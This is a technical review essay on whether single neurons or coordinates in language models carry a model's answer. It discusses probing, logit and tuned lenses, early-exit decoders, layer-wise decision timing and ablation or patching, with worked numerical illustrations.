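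### One coordinate of a fine-tuned model

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) studied residual coordinates in models they had fine-tuned for one classification task at a time. A few coordinates of a model's last layer vary far more than the rest. Rudman and colleagues call a coordinate an outlier dimension if its variance is at least five times the average. Earlier work they cite traces these outliers to word frequency, because common tokens have much larger values in these dimensions than rare ones.

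They took the coordinate with the largest variance, chose whichever of 201 thresholds worked best on the training data, and tested it on new examples. In GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, this coordinate scored 91.69% on SST-2, against 91.77% for the full model. They then repeated the search for every coordinate in the last layer. The next table gives some of their results on QNLI.

| Fine-tuned model | Full model | Coordinate with the largest variance | Best coordinate |
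|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.1% | 69.7% | 89.7% |
| RoBERTa | 92.8% | 59.7% | 91.8% |
| ALBERT | 91.3% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-2 | 87.8% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 80.1% | 62.9% | 67.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 91.4% | 91.4% | 93.8% |

(GPT-2's best coordinate scores slightly less than its largest-variance one, so the last two columns must come from slightly different evaluations.)

The coordinate with the largest variance classifies well in some models and badly in others, and Rudman and colleagues don't know why. But nearly every model has some coordinate that classifies almost as well as the full model. In BERT, it was the one with the fifth-largest variance.

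They also report seven cases in which one coordinate beat the full model. The three most pronounced were Pythia-410M on QNLI, Pythia-410M on QQP (a question-matching task), and RoBERTa on RTE (a small inference task). All the scores for these three are multiples of 1/128, to the precision given. If the evaluation covered 128 examples, the gains amount to three, five and four more correct answers, which could easily result from choosing the best of several hundred coordinates.

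Fine-tuning offers a simple explanation for why single coordinates do so well here. Training pushes the last-layer vectors for the two answers apart, until a linear classifier can separate them easily. Suppose they differ by a distance $\Delta$ along a direction $u$ of length 1, and every coordinate has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then coordinate $i$ has

$$d'_i = \frac{|u_i|\,\Delta}{\sigma}$$

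With 768 coordinates, a typical $|u_i|$ is about 0.036. If $\Delta = 3\sigma$, a typical coordinate has a d′ of 0.11 and matches the model's answer 52% of the time. If fine-tuning increases $\Delta$ to $50\sigma$, the same coordinate matches it about 82% of the time, and a coordinate with three times the typical $|u_i|$ matches it more than 99% of the time. That larger coordinate would match nearly all of the model's answers, including the wrong ones, so its accuracy would be close to the model's.

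Training may come to rely on outlier dimensions quickly because they already vary a lot between inputs, so a small change in the classifier's weight on one has a large effect on the output. This is a guess, but it fits the finding that coordinates with higher variance usually classified better. All of these coordinates are in the last layer of models trained for the task, where a finished answer is least surprising.

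### Why units line up with a feature, and why they often don't

Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinearity, which makes training somewhat more likely to align meaningful features with single neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studies MLP neurons for this reason. It tests more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or a word's part of speech, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Its method, sparse probing, trains a linear classifier on at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, it finds the single neuron that best classifies the property and fits a threshold to that neuron's activation.

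The activity of some single neurons closely tracked one property of the text. One neuron in the seventh of Pythia 1B's 16 layers was active on code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the neuron responded to it only in Go code. Other neurons responded to French or to patent documents.

Superposition works against single-neuron classification. A layer can represent many more features than it has neurons if each neuron responds to many unrelated features and each feature activates a different combination of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues saw this with 21 compound words, including "social security". They found many neurons that almost perfectly separated a compound from phrases containing only one of its words, but in a larger sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the values of three of these neurons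 separated "social security" from everything else almost perfectly.

An example with invented numbers shows why combining neurons works. Suppose that "social security" makes up one in 100,000 word pairs in ordinary text, and that each of three neurons responds to it and to a random 1% of all other pairs. Each neuron then responds to about 1,000 other pairs for every "social security". All three respond together to only one in a million other pairs, so when they do, the pair is "social security" about 91% of the time.

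High accuracy on a balanced test doesn't make a unit specialised. If half the examples were "social security" and the rest were random word pairs, one neuron would be right 99.5% of the time. Similarly, a LLaVA coordinate could do well on POPE and also respond to French, arithmetic or pictures of food, because POPE tests only for the presence of objects.

Word pairs can share neurons, an arrangement called superposition, with little interference because only one pair can end at any position. The language of a document affects nearly every token and occurs together with many other features, so sharing a neuron would cause constant interference. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is why such features have dedicated neurons. Sentiment in a network trained only on product reviews also affects nearly every token and occurs with many other features. The answer to a yes/no question matters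 at just a few positions in ordinary text, so this argument gives less reason to expect a dedicated neuron for it.

Larger models also seem to depend less on any one neuron. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero, the prediction error on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest.

### Rankings that depend on the probe

Most of these studies rank units, and the rankings can be misleading. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticised the common practice of ranking neurons with a probe and then judging the ranking by the same probe's accuracy. That accuracy depends on the quality of the classifier as well as the choice of neurons, so it can be high for a bad ranking or low for a good one.

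To separate the two, they gave rankings from each of three methods to two classifiers, one linear and one that modelled the neurons' values as normal distributions. The data covered grammatical properties such as number and tense in nine languages. For some properties, the normal-distribution classifier did better with randomly ordered neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the linear classifier did with its own top neurons. The normal-distribution classifier also had lower selectivity, which suggests that it was memorising words.

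Their other objection is that a neuron can contain information that the model doesn't use. They changed the values of highly ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The neurons chosen by the simplest ranking, which they call Probeless, had the most effect. Probeless sorts neurons by the raw difference between their class means, without a classifier. It was not the best ranking for probing, so the neurons most useful to a probe were not always the ones the model used most.

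Sparse probing answers part of this objection. For small $k$, Gurnee and colleagues could find a set of $k$ neurons that was provably the best for their classifier, so a poor ranking of neurons could not explain a poor result. The search for Super Neurons also rules out this explanation, because it scores each coordinate directly by its own accuracy.

Even a perfect search for a neuron depends on the labels. One Pythia neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 on a test set, but in the raw counts, titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. A better search also doesn't show that the model uses the information in the neuron, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that probing gives limited insight into causes.

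Another reply is to compare methods, as Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) did in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. They gave more credit to neurons that several methods selected. The ranking methods shared over 60% of their selections, and Probeless was the most consistent. This overlap makes it less likely that a ranking is an accident of one probe, but it can't show whether the model uses the neurons.

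### Neurons that predict success

The choice between probe weights and mean differences came up again in January 2026, when Dong, Yan and colleagues looked for Qwen3 MLP neurons whose values differ between successful and failed reasoning (*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*). They had a model attempt the same problem several times, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and compared each neuron's average value over the two solutions. They kept the neurons whose average changed sign and differed most.

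On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, neuron 3028 in layer 27 was more active in successful attempts, while neurons 246 and 1908 in layer 26 were more active in failed ones. If these neurons are from the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B and its layers are numbered from zero, they are in the last two layers.

It is unclear how well any one of these neurons predicts success. Dong and colleagues report an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.76 for probes trained on the last token's activations as a whole. Under the normal model, 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of about 1, or 69% accuracy on balanced classes, which is far below the sentiment neuron's performance.

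Some of that signal may reflect how hard the problem is. A separate classifier that used only activations from the prompt, before any reasoning, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on AIME. Comparing pairs of solutions to the same problem removes the effect of difficulty from the choice of neurons, but the probes did not control for it.

Predicting success is also different from knowing the answer. On a yes/no question the two are nearly equivalent, because if you know the model is wrong, you can reverse its answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so knowing that an attempt failed doesn't reveal the correct answer.

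Dong and colleagues used the neurons to build AdaRAS, a method that adjusts their values during reasoning when it predicts a failure. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 60.9% on problems from AIME 2024 and from 40.9% to 54.5% on problems from AIME 2025. These percentages match a rise from 11 to 14 correct out of 23 for 2024 and from 9 to 12 out of 22 for 2025, so each gain is probably three problems. Smaller gains on eight other benchmarks make the result more convincing.

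When they chose neurons by probe weights instead, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 43.5%, below that of the unmodified model. This fits Antverg and Belinkov's finding that mean differences identify neurons the model uses. The support is weak because the result rests on few problems, and probe weights did slightly better on AMC-12, another mathematics competition.

### Words early, answers later

The units that detect words are mostly in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found compound-word neurons in the second to fourth layers of Pythia 1B. They also found that neurons in the first quarter of the MLP layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which is a sign of superposition. Such a neuron barely activates until several inputs push it in the same direction, which is useful for recognising a phrase. Their examples of verb neurons were in slightly later layers, around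 30% of the way through Pythia 6.9B.

Results for syntax depend on the model and the test. Durrani and colleagues found neurons specialised for word-level information in the lower layers and for syntax in the higher ones. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* (2025) instead reports peaks for syntax in Qwen3's early layers.

That study used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". It measured how reliably each neuron's value at the last token separated the acceptable sentence from the unacceptable one, then averaged the scores within each layer. For pairs that tested concepts rather than grammar, these averages peaked in the middle and late layers.

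The conflict over syntax may be smaller than it looks. A few nearby words are often enough to detect a mismatched verb, while a supertag can depend on the structure of the whole sentence. The Qwen3 scores are also averages over many neurons, and they come from pairs of sentences that are otherwise alike. A neuron could separate the two sentences in every pair even if no single threshold worked for all the sentences.

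Task labels show up more clearly in higher layers. Wang and colleagues compared neuron rankings across seven tasks and found that the rankings became more task-specific from the bottom layer of RoBERTa to the top.

Film reviews are a partial exception. In *SPIN*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) selected informative units in each layer of several models, combined each unit's values across the tokens of a text, and trained one classifier on all the selected units. With one selected unit from each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 69.9% for one random unit per layer. With larger selections, it reached 89.7% using only the first 20% of the layers, 93.2% using the first 40%, and 94.9% using all of them.

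Early units, at least in groups, can therefore predict sentiment fairly well, but 89.7% is lower than the word-and-phrase classifier's score on the same reviews. Values combined over a whole review can preserve enough information about its words to predict its sentiment in many cases, as in the randomly initialised copies of BERT. Word counts alone wouldn't be enough for LLaVA to determine whether a photograph contains the object named in the question.

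## How far each layer agrees with the final answer

A single coordinate can't carry an answer that its layer as a whole lacks, so experiments on whole layers suggest how early in the model a search for an answer-carrying coordinate could succeed. Most of these experiments decode an answer from an intermediate layer and count how often it matches the model's output. The match rate depends heavily on the decoder, and a high rate can be weaker evidence than it seems.

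### Three ways to decode a layer

The logit lens applies the model's own output step, a rescaling followed by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to the vector from an earlier layer $l$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x_n^l) = \text{Norm}(x_n^l)\,W_U$$

The final vector is $x_n^l$ plus everything the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens replaces these additions with zero, even though their average may be far from zero. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector to every token, the output matrix works correctly only when that vector is present.

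The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed for GPT-2 in 2020, works fairly well on that model but fails on several others. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers is often the last token the model read. The lens also systematically favours some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions at most layers differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). For comparison, the KL divergence between the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger was 0.0068 bits.

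Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x_n^l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l x_n^l + b_l)$$

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence between the decoded distribution and the model's final one. The lens therefore learns to reproduce the model's predictions, including its mistakes. A probe trained on correct answers can pick up information that the model doesn't use, but the tuned lens's training objective encourages this much less. Belrose and colleagues tested this by finding the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output and removing them from the model's activations. These directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output as well.

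A trained exit head goes further and gives each layer its own output matrix $W_l$:

$$\text{ExitHead}_l(x_n^l) = \text{Norm}_l(x_n^l)\,W_l$$

A new output matrix trained for a layer is a linear probe with one class for every token in the vocabulary. It is more flexible than the tuned lens but has many more weights to learn, because a vocabulary usually has at least ten times as many tokens as the residual stream has dimensions. Belrose and colleagues found that new output matrices needed more training data than the tuned lens and often gave worse predictions.

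For a yes/no question, the output of each of these decoders depends only on the sign of one weighted sum (ignoring the rescaling). The logit lens uses the fixed weights $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$, while the other two learn theirs. A threshold on a scalar unit is the extreme case, with only one nonzero weight.

### How much training the decoder matters

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) attached exit heads to three of Mistral 7B's 32 blocks (layers). Each head started as a copy of the model's output step, so before training it worked as a logit lens. The table shows how often each head's top token matched the full model's.

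| Exit point | Share of the blocks | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 15 | 47% | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| Block 23 | 72% | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| Block 27 | 84% | 33.7% | 49.4% |

At block 15, training raised the agreement by 25 points, to more than five times its level without training. The model was the same in both cases, so the increase reflects information that was already in the layer, in a form that the model's output matrix couldn't use. A low logit-lens score is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks the answer. This applies to the logit-lens curves for LLaVA in the work on cross-modal information flow, which stayed near zero until the middle layers. It doesn't apply to the blocking experiments in that work, which don't depend on a lens.

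Even the figures for trained heads are probably too low. Mistral's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each head has about 131 million weights, and Salfati trained it on only about 8,000 tokens of text. When Salfati used 866,000 tokens and twenty times as many training steps, agreement reached 35–53% across Mistral and two smaller models. Salfati's paper is a preprint from a company researcher, and the results of its longer training run contradict its claim that 30% of tokens are "computationally easy". Its comparison between trained and untrained heads is more convincing.

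Salfati also let the model stop early whenever an exit head's confidence reached 95%. This saved 6.4% of the computation but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 11.3 to 15.6. The heads often gave high confidence to tokens that the full model would not have predicted. So an intermediate layer can contain a lot of information about the answer without reliably showing whether it is safe to stop there.

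### Two candidates or 32,000

These figures seem to count against the idea that early layers hold answers, but they measure agreement on open text. A yes/no answer is much easier to decode, because random guessing already agrees with the model on half of the questions and the decoder only has to get one comparison right, between "yes" and "no".

Suppose decoding from a middle layer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit. Before the noise, the model's chosen token leads each rival by 3. With one rival, the decoder picks the model's token 98% of the time. With 1,000 such rivals at the same layer and noise level, it picks the model's token only 41% of the time, because the noise is more likely to lift at least one rival above that token.

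Open text also contains many near-ties. If a model gives "sunny" a probability of 21% and "warm" 20%, a tiny change in the logits reverses their order. The match rate counts this as a complete failure, even though the two distributions are almost identical.

How early the final answer becomes the top prediction also depends on the kind of word. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used tuned lenses to find the first layer at which this happened. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, it was about layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, a function word or punctuation mark was almost twice as likely as a content word to be the top prediction already.

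A token's position in the answer also affects how early it emerges. When Pythia-6.9B gave a factual answer three tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token emerged at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones are already part of the input. An average agreement rate over ordinary text mixes all these cases, so we can't infer from the 30% rate at block 15 what a decoder would score there on questions about dogs, and that rate neither supports nor contradicts the Super Neurons result.

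### The limits of an agreement rate

On two-way questions, agreement means most where the model is wrong, because two accurate classifiers agree on most questions anyway. To put numbers on this, let $a$ be the unit's accuracy, $m$ the model's accuracy, and $e$ the share of the model's mistakes that the unit repeats. They are both wrong on $(1-m)e$ of the questions. They are both right on $a - (1-m)(1-e)$, which is the unit's accuracy minus the cases where only the unit is right. Adding the two gives

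$$\text{AR} = a + m - 1 + 2(1-m)e$$

On the 3,000 POPE probing questions, LLaVA's best unit makes 225 mistakes (92.5% accuracy) and the model makes 279 (90.7%). The unit can share at most 225 of the model's mistakes, so $e$, the fraction of the model's mistakes that the unit also makes, lies between 0 and 0.81.

| Relation between the mistakes | Agreement on all questions | Model's mistakes that the unit repeats |
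|---|---|---|
| They never make the same mistake | 83.2% | 0 of 279 |
| They make mistakes independently | 84.6% | about 21 of 279 |
| The unit makes no mistakes of its own | 98.2% | 225 of 279 |

The Super Neurons agreement curve combines the questions that the model gets right and wrong, so readers have to calculate from the overall rate how often a unit repeats the model's mistakes. The possible overall rates all fall within 15 points of each other, but agreement on the questions that the model gets wrong can range from 0% to 81%, and would be about 7.5% if the mistakes were independent. An overall rate of 90%, for example, would mean that the unit repeats about 37% of the model's mistakes, five times as many as it would by chance.

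Shared mistakes still don't prove that the unit and the model use the same signal, because some questions are hard. Suppose both guess at random on the same 18.6% of the questions and get the rest right. Each would be 90.7% accurate and would repeat half of the other's mistakes, with no connection between them. Wrong labels have a similar effect. If the benchmark's label misses a small dog in the background, a unit and a model that both detect the dog will both be marked wrong.

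A second model of similar accuracy would provide a baseline. If the unit repeated 60% of LLaVA's mistakes but only 30% of the other model's, hard questions and bad labels could hardly explain the gap. Questions with four options also help, because two independent wrong answers would match only a third of the time if all wrong options were equally likely.

### Choosing an option and choosing its letter

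Research on where answers form has mostly used multiple-choice questions. These questions add a step, because the model has to choose an option and then produce its letter.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found that matching an answer to its letter is a separate skill from identifying the answer. They tested Chinchilla, a family of models from Google DeepMind, on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% when it had to choose a letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each option. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

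The researchers then looked for the components of the large model that raise the correct letter's logit at the last prompt position. Because the final logits are a sum over components, they could calculate each component's direct contribution to that logit and subtract its average contribution to the logits of all four letters. The model has 80 layers with 64 heads and one MLP each, or 5,200 components. Just 45, made up of 32 heads and 13 MLPs, supplied 80% of the total positive contribution over 128 prompts. Some of the heads attended strongly to the correct letter in the list of options and copied it to the output.

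Lieberum and colleagues tested these components causally with activation patching, replacing the components' activations with those from a prompt with a different correct answer. Replacing all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance on the second prompt's answer. When components were replaced individually, the two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, while a head in layer 24 had a large total effect because it supplied the letter-copying heads with information about the correct option. A component's direct contribution to the answer can therefore be a poor guide to its importance.

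In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) located where smaller open models choose the answer letter. One of their tasks used questions like "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with four lettered options. They made two versions of each question, with the right colour under different letters, and used only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. Then they copied the vector at the last prompt position from one run into the other, one layer at a time.

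In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the vector at layers before 24 didn't change the predicted letter. Copying it at layer 24 switched the answer to the other run's letter. Layer 24 was also the key layer for HellaSwag, a harder benchmark about how everyday situations continue, although layers 22 and 23 had small effects there. The key layers varied between models and with the number of solved examples in the prompt, but not much between datasets.

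With the logit lens, the correct letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29, after the copied vector had already determined the outcome. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that turning the model's choice into a high score for the right token takes a couple of layers. When the options had unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the letters in the prompt only in a late layer. Applied before that layer, the lens would show a high score for a letter that wasn't among the options.

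Gupta and colleagues describe a similar sequence on four tasks, including MMLU and sentiment classification. In the first half of the network, the tuned lens shows the valid options (A to D, or "positive" and "negative") rising to the top of the ranking. In the second half, the order of those options changes until one wins. In sentiment classification, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer, regardless of the text.

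To check this without a lens, they copied a vector from a sentiment question into a run on an MMLU question. When they copied it in an early layer of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they copied it in a layer after the options had reached the top of the ranking, the model answered "positive" or "negative". So the middle layers had already fixed which kind of answer to give. A decoder that compares only "Yes" and "No" skips this first stage, which is another reason it can work at a layer where open-text decoding fails.

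### The decision can come before the last position

All these experiments read or changed the last prompt position. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined an earlier position, the newline after the final option. They used 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 questions that only required copying a colour from the prompt. The models were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, with 36.

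Linear probes were trained on the science questions to identify the winning option. At the newline, the probes became accurate in the middle layers, before the model had processed the word "Answer". At the tokens of the answer prompt, "Answer: (", accuracy stayed low until the later layers and then rose sharply.

The two sets of probes detected different information. Wong and colleagues kept the options in the same order but gave them new letters, without retraining the probes. At the newline, accuracy fell sharply in all layers when the probes were scored against the new letter, but stayed high in the middle layers when they were scored against the option's place in the list. Probes just before the answer showed the reverse pattern. The model seems to select an option soon after reading the list and attach a letter to it later.

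The paper sometimes describes the probes' targets as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model chose. On easy questions these are nearly always the same, so the results don't show whether the probes at the newline would predict the model's answer when the model was about to make a mistake.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether the model used the information. They took two prompts with different correct answers and, in the second, replaced only the part of the activation that the probes read with its value from the first. They scored the effect much like the restoration measure of Salazar and colleagues, but with logits instead of probabilities. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the logit of the first prompt's answer rises to its level on the first prompt. The score was close to 0 at the newline after the last option, where a probe could already identify the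 winner, and at the word "Answer". It rose above 1 at the final "(".

Another of their interventions changed a single number per option. They had trained a probe to score each option as right or wrong from the newline after it. In the second prompt, they overwrote this score for two options so that the option with the first prompt's winning letter had a correct option's score. This restored between 38% and 87% of the logit difference, depending on the model and prompt type. This is good evidence that one number can influence an answer, but the number is a weighted sum over thousands of coordinates, so it is much closer to a linear probe than to a scalar unit.

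The results of the two interventions are consistent if the model produces the letter by comparing the separate scores stored after each option and makes little use of the summary stored after the last option. Wong and colleagues caution that a direct comparison may be unfair because the interventions changed different numbers of dimensions.

An earlier position didn't mean an earlier layer, which is the important detail for the Super Neurons question. The probes for single options were weak in the first layers of both models. On the colour questions, they didn't separate right and wrong options perfectly until layer 12 in Llama (43% of the way up) and layer 20 in Qwen (56%), even though the task only required finding a colour that the prompt had already named.

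### Fewer dimensions than coordinates

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) found the same general timing at the last prompt position in 28 open models. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, they applied the logit lens to every layer on multiple-choice tasks about grammar, news topics, exam subjects, sentiment and causes. They also estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that could describe its activations without much loss.

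One of their three estimators shows how this works. For each question, it finds the two other questions with the most similar activations and divides the larger distance by the smaller. If the activations fill a $d$-dimensional surface, the ratio $\mu$ should follow

$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-d}$$

The median ratio is 1.15 when $d = 5$ and 1.035 when $d = 20$, so the observed ratios give an estimate of $d$.

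The dimension of the MLP outputs rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. On MMLU, the sharpest increase in the logit lens's accuracy always came after the peak. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as compression shortly before the model's answer is settled, but they describe the evidence as correlational. The lens could also account for some of the delay, since it detected Olmo's answer late.

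The size of the estimates may matter more for scalar units than the peak. Most estimates fell between 5 and 37, in models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates, so the coordinates must share a lot of information. This makes good single units much easier to find.

A linear probe can reach 93% on a layer with a total d′ of 3. If the layer's 4,096 coordinates had independent noise and the answer lay in a random direction, the best coordinate would score about 54%, as calculated earlier. If the coordinates were instead random mixtures of only 20 independent directions with equal variance, one of which carried the answer, the best coordinate would score about 78%, even though none of them was special. This is only an illustration, because a curved 20-dimensional surface can bend through many more than 20 straight directions. It suggests that a single unit in a late layer may predict the answer well without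 being a dedicated "yes" neuron. This explanation helps less with the first layer, because the answer would first have to be one of the few things that vary there.

### When an earlier layer is right and the output is wrong

The Super Neurons paper reports units that outperform the model, possibly because later layers sometimes replace a good answer with a worse one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found a clear case of this in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models up to 40 solved examples before each question, with either correct or systematically wrong labels. For instance, every positive film review might be labelled "negative".

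"Overthinking the Truth" used the logit lens to decode a prediction from every layer, on fourteen text classification datasets. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt had correct or incorrect labels. After what the paper calls a critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with incorrect ones. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

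The next table gives average accuracies for the full model and for versions with parts of the later layers set to zero. For GPT-J, "later" means after layer 16.

| Model | Examples | Full model | Without later layers | Without later attention heads | Without later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Wrong labels | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-J | Correct labels | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
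| GPT2-XL | Wrong labels | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | Wrong labels | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

Removing GPT-J's later layers raised its accuracy by ten points when the examples were wrong and lowered it by only 1.5 points when they were right. Removing only the attention heads in those layers had almost the same effect, so the heads cause most of the loss in accuracy. Halawi and colleagues traced this loss to heads that attend to the wrong labels in earlier examples and copy them. Removing five such heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples on average. The effect was much weaker in the other two models. GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 points could easily be noise, since the standard errors are about 1.5 points.

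On two-class tasks, these accuracies allow fairer comparisons than those between Super Neurons and LLaVA. Halawi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median for the dataset. This gives the full model a fitted threshold too, so a preference for one label can't explain why an earlier layer does better.

Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to extend the finding to more models. They also used the sequence of decoded predictions across layers to detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to change what a model does), often with nearly perfect accuracy. The predictions from earlier layers can therefore contain information that the final answer alone doesn't.

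These results don't support the idea that the first layers hold a finished answer. Layer 16 of GPT-J's 28 layers is 57% of the way through the model. Halawi and colleagues improved Llama2-7B's results on all fourteen datasets by stopping it at layer 19 of 32, or 59% of the way through. Their prompts were deliberately misleading, and the harm came from specific attention heads that copied false labels. POPE's questions contain no such labels for late heads to copy, so a unit that beats LLaVA on POPE needs another explanation.

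### How models use their depth

These studies place most decisions in the middle of the network or later. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined what the remaining layers do, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model on ten maths word problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what many later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers, but it affected the current output token about as much as skipping one in the first half. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier tokens hardly affected later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens results are consistent with this. From about the middle of the network, the lens's distribution moved quickly towards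 the final one, and its top five tokens overlapped more and more with the model's.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the layers gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token. The sample of ten problems is small, but they report similar results for other Llama and Qwen models. They also found no sign that harder problems use more layers. When they trained linear maps between the layers of a shallow Qwen model and a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. This supports comparing models by percentage of depth instead of layer number.

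Salfati's measurements on Mistral are consistent with this. A linear map from a block's input predicted only 17% of the variance in what the first block added to the residual stream, compared with 93% for the last block. Where the remaining layers are nearly linear, a linear decoder can approximate much of their computation. A decoder at layer 1 would have to approximate 31 layers, many of which are far from linear. The pattern isn't universal, since the linear map predicted about 95% of the variance at every depth in GPT-2.

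*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar rise in a different kind of model, which fills in blanks throughout a text over several passes. Decoding its early layers with the output matrix recovered few of the final tokens, and accuracy increased in later layers.

In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio (2026) used tuned lenses on ten models to estimate the depth at which the prediction for each word settles. People read words more slowly when the predictions settled later, even when the final layer gave the words equal probability. Including this depth improved predictions of reading times slightly, by an amount that varied between collections of texts. Untrained networks gave no improvement, which suggests that this depth reflects something the models learned.

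The exits at layers 12 and 15 of LLaVA's 32 layers are compatible with the evidence from text-only models. They are slightly early, but a yes/no question needs only one comparison, and the Super Neurons search had 3,000 labelled examples to find it. The exit at layer 1 is much harder to reconcile with that evidence.

Gupta and colleagues found that a fitted decoder usually recovers little from the first layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the decoder's top predictions at that layer were among the ten most common tokens in English text, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of those common guesses and nearly all of the rarer ones. To test whether the decoder favoured common tokens because they appeared so often in its training data, they trained another in which the most frequent token had only a thousandth of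 its usual influence. That token still dominated the early predictions. Without context, guessing a common word is the best strategy. For a yes/no question, the equivalent is to give the more common answer, which scores 50% on a balanced set.

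## Whether changing a single unit changes the answer

Only an intervention can show whether a model uses a unit. The clearest results come from MLP neurons in text-only models, where changing a single neuron can have effects ranging from flipping the answer to making no measurable difference, depending on the neuron.

### Four ways to change a value

For a yes/no question, the natural thing to measure is the gap between the two logits, $D = \text{logit(Yes)} - \text{logit(No)}$. If $a$ is the unit's normal value on a question and $a'$ is the value that replaces it, the effect is

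$$\Delta D = D(a') - D(a)$$

Everything before the unit stays the same, and the model recomputes everything after it. There are four common choices for $a'$:

- Zero ablation sets it to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many questions.
- Clamping sets it to the same chosen value on every question.
- Patching copies the unit's value from another question, usually one with a different answer.

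If the later layers respond in proportion to the change, then $\Delta D = g\,(a' - a)$, where $g$ is the change in $D$ per unit increase in activation.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, both have the value 7 whenever the correct answer is "yes" and 3 whenever it is "no". A threshold of 5 on either neuron then gives the correct answer every time. The later layers use A's output, with $g = 0.4$. Nothing uses B's output, as with the dog neuron described earlier, so its $g$ is 0.

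| Intervention | $\Delta D$ for A, "yes" question | $\Delta D$ for A, "no" question | $\Delta D$ for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −2.8 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Set to the mean (5) | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Clamp at 7 | 0 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Patch from the opposite question | −1.6 | +1.6 | 0 |

No probe could tell A from B, because their values are identical on every question.

The table also shows why the type of intervention matters. Suppose the model's normal $D$ is +1 on "yes" questions and −1 on "no" questions. Patching A then flips both answers, and mean ablation flips neither. Zero ablation makes the model answer "no" to everything, but most of its effect comes from removing A's average value of 5. This lowers $D$ by 2 on both kinds of question and has nothing to do with telling them apart.

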